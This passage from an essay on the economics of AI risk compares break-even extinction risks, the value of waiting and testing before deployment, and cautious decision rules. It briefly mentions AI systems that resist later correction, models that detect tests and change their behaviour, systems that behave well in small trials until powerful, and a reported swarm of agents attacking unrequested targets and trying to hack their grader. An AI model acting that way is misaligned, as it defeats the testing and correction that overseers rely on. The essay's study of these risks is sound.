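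His second model has a single extinction risk at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for four kinds of success:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
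| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, raising the score from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of about 14 percent if people would otherwise stay at today's level. The table's figure is only half that because ordinary growth would take people part of the way to the ceiling anyway. If γ is 1 or less, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists often assume that γ is above 1.

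Halving the death rate changes the results far more than infinite wealth does, at least when γ is 2 or 3. Longer life has no ceiling in this model, and it is measured in the same units as the risk of extinction. Jones uses a net discount rate of 1 percent. With that rate in Bostrom's formula, cutting the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent raises the discounted length of a life from 50 years to 67, which alone justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction. If the death rate fell to Bostrom's 0.07 percent, the justified risk would be 46 percent.

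Much of the disagreement between the philosopher and the economist is therefore about whether AI will extend lifespans. The low cutoffs apply if we expect AI to speed up growth but leave lifespans ordinary. If we expect it to cure ageing, the cutoffs are high, unless safer tools could do the same.

### A risk that continues after launch

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious still. They compare an economy in which people keep making the important decisions, which grows by 1.75 percent a year, with one that AI runs entirely. The automated economy could grow about as fast as computing power, whose growth they put at 20 to 30 percent a year. In their model, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might forgo transformative AI altogether if the risk couldn't be reduced to zero. This result can change only if well-being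 has no upper limit.

Their formula shows why the planner accepts so little risk. In one of their settings, well-being is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive. If people already consume ten times that minimum (a figure invented for illustration), they have 90 percent of the well-being that any amount of money could give them. Infinite wealth would then justify a risk of at most 10 percent, and less if the economy would also grow without the AI. But the formula covers only consumption and humanity's survival, so it omits the longer individual lives that account for Bostrom's high figure and the higher cutoffs in Jones's table.

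Growiec and Prettner also include a danger that the other two models leave out. AI might take over with good aims and still cause a disaster later, if circumstances changed and it resisted correction. They write the chance of doom as:

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its aims are wrong from the start, and p₄ the chance that an AI with good aims can't be corrected later. If each is 50 percent, the total is about 19 percent. Without the second term, it would be 12.5 percent.

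A continuing danger would also greatly reduce Bostrom's break-even risk. Suppose that, after a successful launch, superintelligence still had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year. People would then live for another 93 years on average instead of 1,400, and the break-even risk at launch would fall from 97 percent to 57 percent. The 1,400-year average assumes that superintelligence stays safe for many centuries after launch.

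### Paying to lower the risk

A risk below the break-even level can still be higher than it needs to be. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much of GDP they should spend to make it safer. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent and the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP.

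In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in ten years. Safety work can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for the decade, even if it places no value on future generations. He also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

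These percentages look too high for the inputs. In the main example, spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it would cost about $85,000 per person. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The equations measure spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in multiples of one year's income, so safety spending looks ten times as worthwhile as it is.

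The basic idea doesn't depend on those equations. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. In Jones's main example, it would lower the risk by only about 0.03 points. But if the risk were 10 percent, as high as many of the survey estimates, and safety work removed the same share of it, the reduction would be 0.3 points and the spending would be worthwhile. The answer depends most on how much safety spending reduces the risk, and nobody has good evidence of that.

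### Counting future generations

All of these results change on the impersonal view. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues for long delays from this view. If, for example, humanity could flourish for a billion years, waiting a year would lose a billionth of that future, while one percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it on average. Lowering the risk by one point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years, if the wait were safe.

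On this view, the 1,400-year lifespan may not count as a benefit. If the Earth has room for eight billion people, they live eight billion years of life every year, whether each lives to 70 or to 1,400. Longer lives then mean fewer births, and the total stays the same. If life got no better and humanity lasted equally long either way, launching would have no benefit, so the break-even risk would be zero. If life became twice as good, the break-even risk compared with never launching would be 50 percent. But a later, safer launch would be better than launching now or never launching.

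If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk in Jones's model from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent with γ = 2, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespan doubles the population. That justifies a 50 percent risk of extinction if every life counts equally.

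Jones compares using AI now with never using it, so this result doesn't refute *Astronomical Waste*. Someone who cares about the distant future could wait a century for a safer system and lose hardly any of those extra lives. The result also holds only if the world can support the extra people.

Other dangers to humanity can make some AI risk worth taking even on the impersonal view. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighs the one-time risk of launching superintelligence against the risks that build up while humanity goes without it. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept more risk, so better safety techniques could backfire if they persuade such people to launch sooner.

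Discounting can also lead to the strange conclusion that rapid growth now outweighs extinction later, even if that extinction is certain. Without discounting, as Growiec and Prettner point out, a world in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, and no amount of growth can make up for losing it.

### Objections to counting years of life

Haggstrom describes Bostrom's 2026 paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position Haggstrom finds "abhorrent", and says the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. The label is partly fair, because Bostrom favours moving quickly towards superintelligence, but he also favours a possible pause before full deployment. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and wants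 to know what it implies.

One reader objected to a footnote which says that x can stand for the expected share of people who die. Under that reading, killing 97 percent of humanity so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would also meet the condition for launching. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, though the average number of years is the same as in the original gamble. Bostrom responds that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be misleading. The simple model leaves out how the years are distributed, for example between old and young.

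The objection works against anyone who decides by the average alone. Everyone faces the same odds in the original gamble, whereas in the reader's version 240 million people may benefit from the deaths of nearly eight billion others. But the reader's version is better in one respect, because the survivors could have children and humanity would continue. Life expectancy doesn't reflect either difference. Jones acknowledges a similar gap in his own model, which treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may rightly accept more risk for themselves than for humanity, since humanity can recover from individual deaths by having children.

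Another critic complained that the model leaves out much of what people care about, including their children's happiness, the world's survival, and perhaps living in a world they understand. In the critic's view, the surgery analogy lets a planner decide about the operation without asking what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that anyone can study the trade-offs to inform the choice, whoever ends up making it. He countered concern for children with concern for parents, as he does in the paper. He also suggested that AI could help people understand the world, since most people already use technology they can't explain.

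His answer about the end of the world is weaker. He says this wish belongs in a separate study of how to minimise existential risk, which he has set aside and may never write. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but a decision-maker has to consider the wish, and it could easily be strong enough to reverse the result.

A third critic applied the same reasoning to earlier generations. Suppose people in the year 1300 had 25 more years to live on average, and an alchemist offered them a potion with a 2 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 98 percent chance of killing everyone. Two percent of 1,400 is 28, which is more than 25, so by this reasoning they should have drunk it, and almost certainly nobody would be alive today. People alive today are glad that their ancestors didn't reason this way. Bostrom could answer that governments and voters rarely give much weight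 to people who will live centuries from now. That is true, but it doesn't show that they should decide that way.

### Fates worse than death

In all of these models, people either live well after a launch or die. Growiec and Prettner mention deliberate misuse by malevolent people, but leave it out and warn that the total risk is therefore greater than the one they study. An AI that serves a cruel ruler can be added to Bostrom's model easily. Let a be the probability that launching leads to such a regime. Suppose that its victims also live for 1,400 years, and that each of those years is as bad as a year after a successful launch is good. Launching then raises the expected value of people's lives if:

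(1 − x − a) × 1,400 − a × 1,400 > 40

which simplifies to:

x < 97.1% − 2a

With a 20 percent chance of abuse, the acceptable risk of death falls from 97 percent to about 57 percent. With a 50 percent chance, launching isn't worthwhile even with no risk of death. The next table shows how the result depends on how bad the abuse is. The probabilities are all illustrative.

| Chance of abuse | Abuse no worse than death | As bad as success is good | Ten times as bad |
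|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 87% | 42% |
| 10% | 87% | 77% | Never launch |
| 20% | 77% | 57% | Never launch |
| 50% | 47% | Never launch | Never launch |

Abuse has such a large effect because death can take away only the years that people would otherwise have had. In this model, extinction takes 40 years from the average person. The abusive outcome also takes those 40 years, and it adds 1,400 terrible ones because the medicine that makes success so valuable also keeps the victims alive. The loss is therefore 36 times as large.

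Abuse matters even more in the cautious versions of the models, where success is worth less. With a 3 percent discount rate, a 20 percent chance of abuse lowers the acceptable risk of death from 44 percent to 4 percent. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and infinite wealth, a 3.6 percent chance of an equally extreme bad outcome is enough to rule out AI.

These results assume that the regime lasts and that its victims can't escape it, even by death. But a tyrant might not give his enemies the new medicine. If they lived only another 40 years, a 20 percent chance of abuse would lower the acceptable risk of death to 77 percent rather than 57. The results also depend on whether life under the regime is worse than death or only much worse than life today. If each year were worth a fifth of an ordinary one, 1,400 of them would count as 280 ordinary years, seven times what people have now. The formula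 would then favour launching even if dictatorship were certain. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has a reason to doubt that years of life can simply be added up.

The 20 percent chance of abuse is measured across all launches, including those that kill everyone. If instead one in five of the launches that people survived led to abuse, the acceptable risk of death would be 95 percent, because the chance of abuse would fall as the risk of death rose. In both cases, the chance of a good outcome has to exceed the chance of an abusive one by about three percentage points.

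The condition also implies that raising the chance of abuse by one percentage point is as bad as raising the chance of extinction by two. If a safeguard made AI more obedient but raised the chance of abuse by 5 points, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 10 points to be worth having.

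## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

Most of those break-even figures come from comparing launching now with never launching. A developer or government can often wait instead, learn more about the system, and then decide. Waiting delays the system's benefits, but it can still be far better than deploying at once or giving up, especially if a mistake would be permanent.

### Keeping the choice open

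Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that somebody wants to develop before anyone knows how valuable it would be undeveloped. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

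An owner who waits can preserve the land if it turns out to be precious and develop it if it turns out to be ordinary, while an owner who decides today has to pick one option for both cases, whichever is better on average. Apart from any losses from the delay, the owner who waits can't do worse and will often do better. This advantage is called option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

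Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck used equivalent mathematics in their 1994 book on business investment. In their example, a firm can build a factory but can never recover the cost by selling it, and the price of the factory's product will soon rise or fall permanently. Building now may be profitable on average, but a firm that waits can decide not to build if the price falls. Building now gives up that option, and Dixit and Pindyck call this loss "an opportunity cost that must be included" in the cost of investing (quoted in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*). An irreversible act therefore has to be better than both never acting and waiting to decide with better information.

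Option value doesn't always justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that large enough immediate benefits can justify an irreversible act even when more information is on its way. The size of the option value also varies. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

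Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where a government that postpones controls avoids spending money it can't recover but lets warming build up. Similarly, if a patient dies during a delay in deploying an AI that could have saved them, that death is as permanent as one caused by a failed launch, so the comparison should include both.

### A test before deployment

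Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new system has a 90 percent chance of being good, worth +100, and a 10 percent chance of being ruinous, worth −1,000. Never deploying it is worth 0. Deploying it now has an expected value of 90 − 100 = −10, so a developer that has to decide today should not deploy it.

Now suppose the developer can wait for a safety test. Waiting reduces the benefit of a good system from 100 to 95. The test catches 80 percent of ruinous systems and wrongly fails 10 percent of good ones. The developer deploys only if the system passes.

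| System | Test result | Probability | Deploy? | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Pass | 81% | Yes | +77 |
| Good | Fail | 9% | No | 0 |
| Ruinous | Pass | 2% | Yes | −20 |
| Ruinous | Fail | 8% | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **+57** |

If the developer waits, a system that it should otherwise have dropped is worth about +57. Waiting would be worthwhile even if the delay eliminated almost three-quarters of the benefit.

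Two out of every 83 systems that pass are still ruinous, a risk of 2.4 percent. Nine out of every 17 systems that fail are good, but deploying a failed system would be worth about −420 on average, so the developer should hold it back anyway.

A second test would help if it were as accurate as the first, subtracted another 5 points and made its mistakes independently. Deploying only after two passes would be worth about +62, with a remaining risk of about 0.5 percent. A third test would lower the value to +55, because the delays and the rejected good systems would lose more value than the extra safety added. But if every ruinous system that passed the first test also passed the second, two tests would be worth only +46, less than one test alone.

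Whether to test at all depends on how likely the system is to be ruinous:

| Chance that the system is ruinous | Deploy now | Test first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +89 | +83 | Deploy now |
| 5% | +45 | +71 | Test first |
| 10% | −10 | +57 | Test first |
| 40% | −340 | −29 | Never deploy |

In the 5 percent row, a developer that considered only deploying now or never deploying would deploy, and would lose 26 points by not testing first. Without a test, the break-even risk is 9.1 percent. When a test is available, deploying immediately is best only if the risk is below about 1.8 percent. If the risk is above about 30 percent, even passing the test isn't enough to justify deploying.

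### How long to wait

If a system gets gradually safer as researchers work on it, the developer also has to choose when to deploy it. The simplest model of this choice is Binder's (2021). In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, which is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first.

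For example, suppose another year of work would raise the chance of a successful launch from 80 to 82 percent. That is a proportional gain of 2.5 percent. If humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of being destroyed by something else during the year, waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the system gets safer, each further year adds less, and eventually the gain falls to 0.1 percent. If the risk of a failed launch shrinks at a steady rate r, and h is the background hazard, that happens when:

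risk at launch = h ÷ (h + r)

Bostrom's own timing model counts the life expectancy of people alive today instead of humanity's survival. It assumes that safety work reduces the risk of a fatal launch by a fixed percentage each year and that ordinary deaths continue during the wait. His formula is almost the same as Binder's. The main difference is that h becomes the yearly death rate, 2.5 percent, because dying of cancer before the launch is as final for an individual as dying in a failed launch.

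| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch below this risk, if h is a 0.1% extinction hazard | Launch below this risk, if h is a 2.5% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 69% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 0.04% | 1% |

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Someone who wants to maximise humanity's chance of survival should wait about 29 years, while someone who wants to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive should wait eight months. They can disagree this much even if they agree on every fact about the AI, because they count different losses during the wait.

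The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. In Bostrom's results for a starting risk of 50 percent, it is best to launch at once if the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, because too many people would die waiting for a small gain in safety. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. At 90 percent a year it is 1.7 years, because the safety work is soon done. But with a 3 percent discount rate, the best delay rises to 29 years at the 1 percent rate and 11 years at the 10 percent rate, because the centuries of extra life that people might miss count for less.

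The best launch date in these models can still be very dangerous. Bostrom adds discounting, a better quality of life after success and some aversion to risk. Even then, a planner who starts with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, falling by 10 percent a year, should launch when the chance is still 21 percent. Both formulas also assume that failure becomes less likely over time. Technical research may reduce misalignment, but it won't necessarily make a system's owners less likely to abuse it.

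### Fast to capability, then a pause

In Phase 1 of Bostrom's model, no one has a system capable of superintelligence yet, so safety researchers have to work with weaker ones. Phase 2 is the pause between building such a system and deploying it at scale. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Progress then slows as they run out of easier problems.

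One of his eight scenarios has five years of Phase 1, during which the risk falls by 5 percent a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The best pause in Phase 2 depends on the risk at the beginning of Phase 1:

| Risk at the start | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
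|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pause | None | 4 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5 years |

If the risk starts at 50 percent, it falls to about 39 percent over the five years before the system first exists, and then to about 20 percent by the end of a sixteen-month pause. The risk therefore falls more during the pause than during the five years before it.

Bostrom then supposes that the planner can shorten Phase 1 as well. With the scenario and the 50 percent risk unchanged, the best plan is to skip Phase 1 and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would carry a risk of about 26 percent instead of 20, but it would come five years earlier. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the planner should get through Phase 1 quickly and then pause before launch.

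The lengths of these pauses come largely from Bostrom's assumptions. Four months and 1.3 years are exactly when the first two stages of rapid progress end, dates he chose for illustration. If the windfall lasted three years, the best pause would often be longer. Hurrying also relies on being able to pause later. A planner who skipped Phase 1 and then couldn't pause, perhaps because a rival was a few weeks behind, would launch at a risk of 50 percent, compared with 39 percent if the planner had first taken the full five years.

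### A rule instead of a date

A pause of fixed length can't be adjusted to what people learn during it. In Bostrom's testing model, the system's risk is unknown at the start, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut that risk by another fifth. The best plan depends on the results, so the developer launches soon if the system keeps passing and continues the safety work if it keeps failing.

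In the scenario above, systems that began with a 1 percent risk launch after an average of 1.1 years of Phase 2, and those that began at 99 percent launch after 5.5 years. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing delays the average launch from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk from 20 to 17 percent. In a scenario where the system already exists and safety improves faster in the later years, testing instead shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because the developer no longer has to treat every system as if it might be among the worst.

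Expected value improves by at most 3.6 percent in any scenario. Bostrom attributes this small gain partly to the tests, which are infrequent and not very sensitive. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times out of ten, and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times out of ten. Such tests can identify terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a fairly dangerous system from a slightly safer one.

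### Learning before deployment or through it

All of this assumes that people can learn about a system without deploying it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. With dependent learning, only the irreversible act produces the information, which strengthens the case for some immediate action. An oil company, for example, may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down, and Fisher and Hanemann think that environmental decisions more often involve independent learning.

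Economists who study AI have reached different conclusions because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful, where society learns about the risks over time. They find that adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the harm would grow in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly, because more would be lost if it turned out to be harmful. The published version limits this result to cases where the harm would be large. Unregulated companies adopt the technology inefficiently because they don't bear all the harm it does to others.

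Gans (2024) replies that the conclusion depends on how regulators learn. If they can discover harms only when people use AI in the real world, delay postpones that discovery as well as the benefits, so faster adoption may be better. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it after discovering a harm. Gans also points to the damage that uncertainty about future rules can do, citing a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent when it seemed that the law might make more companies liable for them.

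Gans is persuasive about harms that are common, visible and reversible. Testers can't anticipate everything that millions of users will try, and a company can correct or withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. His argument is much weaker for published model weights, which nobody can take back, and it fails for extinction, because nobody would survive to use what was learned.

Developers can often learn from use without deploying at full scale. Fisher and Hanemann point out that even when learning requires some development, it matters how much, and a few exploratory wells may be enough. A release to selected customers could similarly expose many faults before the public relies on a system. However, a misaligned system might behave well in a small trial and misbehave only once it had enough power to succeed, so small trials work best for failures that look the same at every scale.

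### When waiting achieves little

Fisher notes that an option to postpone has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. In the worked example, a delay with no test would reduce the value of deploying from −10 to −14.5.

Trusting a bad test can be worse than not testing. Suppose the test catches only 10 percent of ruinous systems instead of 80. Good and ruinous systems then pass equally often, so a pass is no evidence of safety. A developer that trusted the test would expect +57 but get −13 on average, when it could have had 0 by dropping the system. To be worth using, the test has to catch at least 23 percent of ruinous systems. AI developers have reason to worry about this, since recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

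A rival may also act first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival might release an untested system worth −60 during the wait, and that the developer could prevent this by deploying now. Waiting is still better if the chance of the rival's release is below about 57 percent. If the rival's system is no worse than the developer's own, waiting is better unless the rival is certain to act, because the rival's release would be no worse than deploying now. A developer that skips a useful test because of competition therefore needs to believe that its rival is likely to act and that the rival's system is considerably more dangerous than its own.

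Finally, the people in charge may ignore the results. Bostrom says that the value of testing depends crucially on whether they are willing and able to respond. If the developer in the example deployed half of the systems that failed, the value of testing would fall from +57 to +21. If it deployed all of them, the test would not change any deployment decision, and its value would be −14.5.

### What would the extra time be for?

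When people proposed pausing AI in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

By September 2026, his answer was that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He changed his mind partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that a more capable swarm with similar aims could cause a catastrophe. He thinks that if slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, alignment research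 could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have more time to decide how society should use AI.

Amodei's answer resembles Bostrom's windfall, except that Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from today's models. Whether a year or two is enough depends on how quickly they learn. If a 20 percent risk fell by half each year, it would be 5 percent after two years; if it fell by 10 percent a year, it would still be about 16 percent. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping the researchers. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement, and to resume slowly only if the negotiations fail. Under this rule too, the decision depends on evidence, but the evidence is about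 other countries rather than the AI.

So far, Anthropic has committed to much less than a year. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who need to stop the car rather than slow down a little. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step. His proposed legislation would start with 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend the period.

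Even if safety work reduced risk at the 70 percent yearly rate that Bostrom assumes for the most productive stage, 14 days of it would lower a 20 percent risk only to about 19 percent, and 90 days to about 15 percent. Researchers may also gain less time than the length of a delay suggests. Lifland estimates that if every new model had to wait 60 to 90 days, AI research would be fully automated about two months later. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

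## Should a small or unknown chance of ruin outweigh the average?

The comparisons so far rank options by expected value, which treats a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 points as equal to a certain loss of 10. Many people disagree when the 1,000 points are everything they have. Philosophers and economists have developed several alternatives, some of which rule out deploying even when it has the higher expected value. None of them always recommends against deploying, because not deploying can also end in ruin.

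### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) argues that two rational people can agree on how good and how likely every outcome is and still choose differently, because their attitudes to risk differ. Her example is a choice between a dull, stable job worth 4 and a job at a start-up. The start-up job has a 20 percent chance of being worth 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7. Its expected value is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's 4.

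Buchak builds up the same figure in steps. The start-up guarantees at least 1. It adds an 80 percent chance of 3 more, a 30 percent chance of another 2, and a 1 percent chance of a final 1. Expected value multiplies each step by its probability p. Buchak multiplies it by r(p) instead, where the function r describes how much a person cares about improvements that come with probability p. With outcomes ordered from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ:

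Risk-weighted expected utility = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

P₂ is the probability of getting the second-worst outcome or something better, and so on up to Pₙ. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², so that an 80 percent chance counts as 64 percent and a 30 percent chance as 9 percent. The start-up is then worth only 3.10, so the cautious person takes the stable job.

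Now suppose that the minister in the earlier four-outcome example faces a 3 percent risk of catastrophe. Deploying has an expected value of +17, against +5 for not deploying. With r(p) = p², the order reverses:

Deploying = −1,000 + 0.97² × 800 + 0.87² × 220 + 0.62² × 80 ≈ −50

Not deploying = −40 + 0.9² × 50 = +0.5

The next table shows how the rule shifts weight from the best outcome to the others.

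| Result of deploying | Value | Probability | Weight if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as designed | +100 | 62% | 38% |
| Captured by narrow interests | +20 | 25% | 37% |
| Abusive | −200 | 10% | 18% |
| Catastrophic | −1,000 | 3% | 6% |

Under this rule, the break-even risk of catastrophe falls from 4.1 percent to about 0.55 percent. Squaring is fairly cautious, since under it a coin flip between 0 and 100 points is worth only 25 points. But at a 3 percent risk, much milder caution is enough to change the decision. A minister who valued that coin flip at 44 points, rather than its average of 50, would choose not to deploy.

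The same rule makes little difference in Bostrom's go/no-go model, because death there takes away only 40 years of life while success gives 1,400. If x is the risk of universal death, launching superintelligence is better than not launching it when (1 − x)² × 1,400 is greater than 40. The break-even risk therefore falls from 97 percent to 83 percent.

Risk weighting can favour deployment if not deploying is also dangerous. Suppose, with another invented number, that not deploying carries a small chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000, and that the chance of slow improvement is correspondingly smaller. If this chance of catastrophe exceeds about 2.5 percent, the cautious minister should deploy the system even though it has a 3 percent risk of its own.

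Expected utility theory remains the orthodox view (Briggs 2015, reviewing Buchak's book), and its defenders have a good objection. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, illustrates it with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who values each new species equally. On each of two days, she can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species or one where she has a 50 percent chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none. The second day's gamble succeeds exactly when the first day's fails. If Sheila is cautious and considers each day separately, she sees 98 species, but gambling on both days would guarantee her 100.

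Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows about both choices in advance, she will see that they offset each other and pick the pair of gambles. A regulator could make Sheila's mistake by assessing AI systems one at a time. If one system makes engineered epidemics more likely and another makes them easier to stop, the regulator might reject both. Risk weighting therefore works best when applied to a whole programme of deployments.

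### When nobody knows the probabilities

Buchak's rule still needs a probability for every outcome. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg drew attention to how people behave without one. In his example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because if red were less likely than 50 percent, black would be more likely, and the second urn would be the better bet for black. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

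Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, explain it by giving the decision-maker a set of probability distributions instead of one. The decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected value across the set and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. If the second urn might be all red or all black, a bet on either color has a lowest expected value of zero.

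They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions behaves as though following this rule. The most distinctive condition is that hedging never hurts, meaning that a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either one. Another is that mixing both options with the same sure thing should not change which is better.

Suppose the minister's advisers can say only that the risk of catastrophe is between 1 and 6 percent, and that the chance of a preventable disaster without the system is between 5 and 30 percent. Deploying is then worth between +39 and −16, and not deploying between +7.5 and −5. At the middle of each range, deploying is better by about 10 points. But the rule favours not deploying, because its worst value is −5 rather than −16. If the advisers could rule out a risk of catastrophe above 4 percent, the rule would favour deploying.

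This verdict is stronger than the evidence alone supports. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates two standards. A choice is objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. In the minister's case, neither option meets the objective standard, because deploying is better if the risk is 1 percent and worse if it is 6 percent. Two sensible ministers could see the same evidence and disagree about how to choose between the options.

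The choice of which probabilities to include can decide which option the rule favors. If the minister had to include a forecaster who put the risk at 37 percent, the worst value of deploying would be −357, however many other forecasters disagreed. Leaving out every high estimate would make deploying look safer. The rule can also judge each option under different assumptions, deploying as if the AI were as dangerous as anyone fears, and not deploying as if life without it were. If the same facts would make both dangers large or both small, the minister should compare the options using probabilities that are both high or both low.

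### Losses without a floor

The economist Martin Weitzman worried about a different gap in the evidence, the lack of any experience with extreme global warming. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), he assumes that doubling greenhouse gases carries roughly a 5 percent chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, though he admits that these figures are extremely crude. Observations can't pin down how quickly the probabilities fall as the warming gets worse. He argues that this ignorance produces a "fat tail", in which extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly.

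His result, known as the dismal theorem, depends on how fast probability falls as harm grows. Suppose that each time people's income halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to them, as it does in Jones's model when γ is 2. If each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, the contributions to the average value of an extra dollar are 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on, and the total is finite. If each is half as likely, the contributions are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total is infinite. With a fat tail in Weitzman's sense, the total is infinite whenever people's aversion to risk stays above some positive level. Under cost-benefit analysis, society should then give up almost everything now for a little more income in the worst futures.

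Weitzman did not recommend that. He avoids the infinity by capping the loss, using something like the value economists place on preventing a death but applied to the end of civilisation. But the answer then depends heavily on the cap. An analyst who excludes the worst outcomes because they are unlikely may be excluding the ones that matter most.

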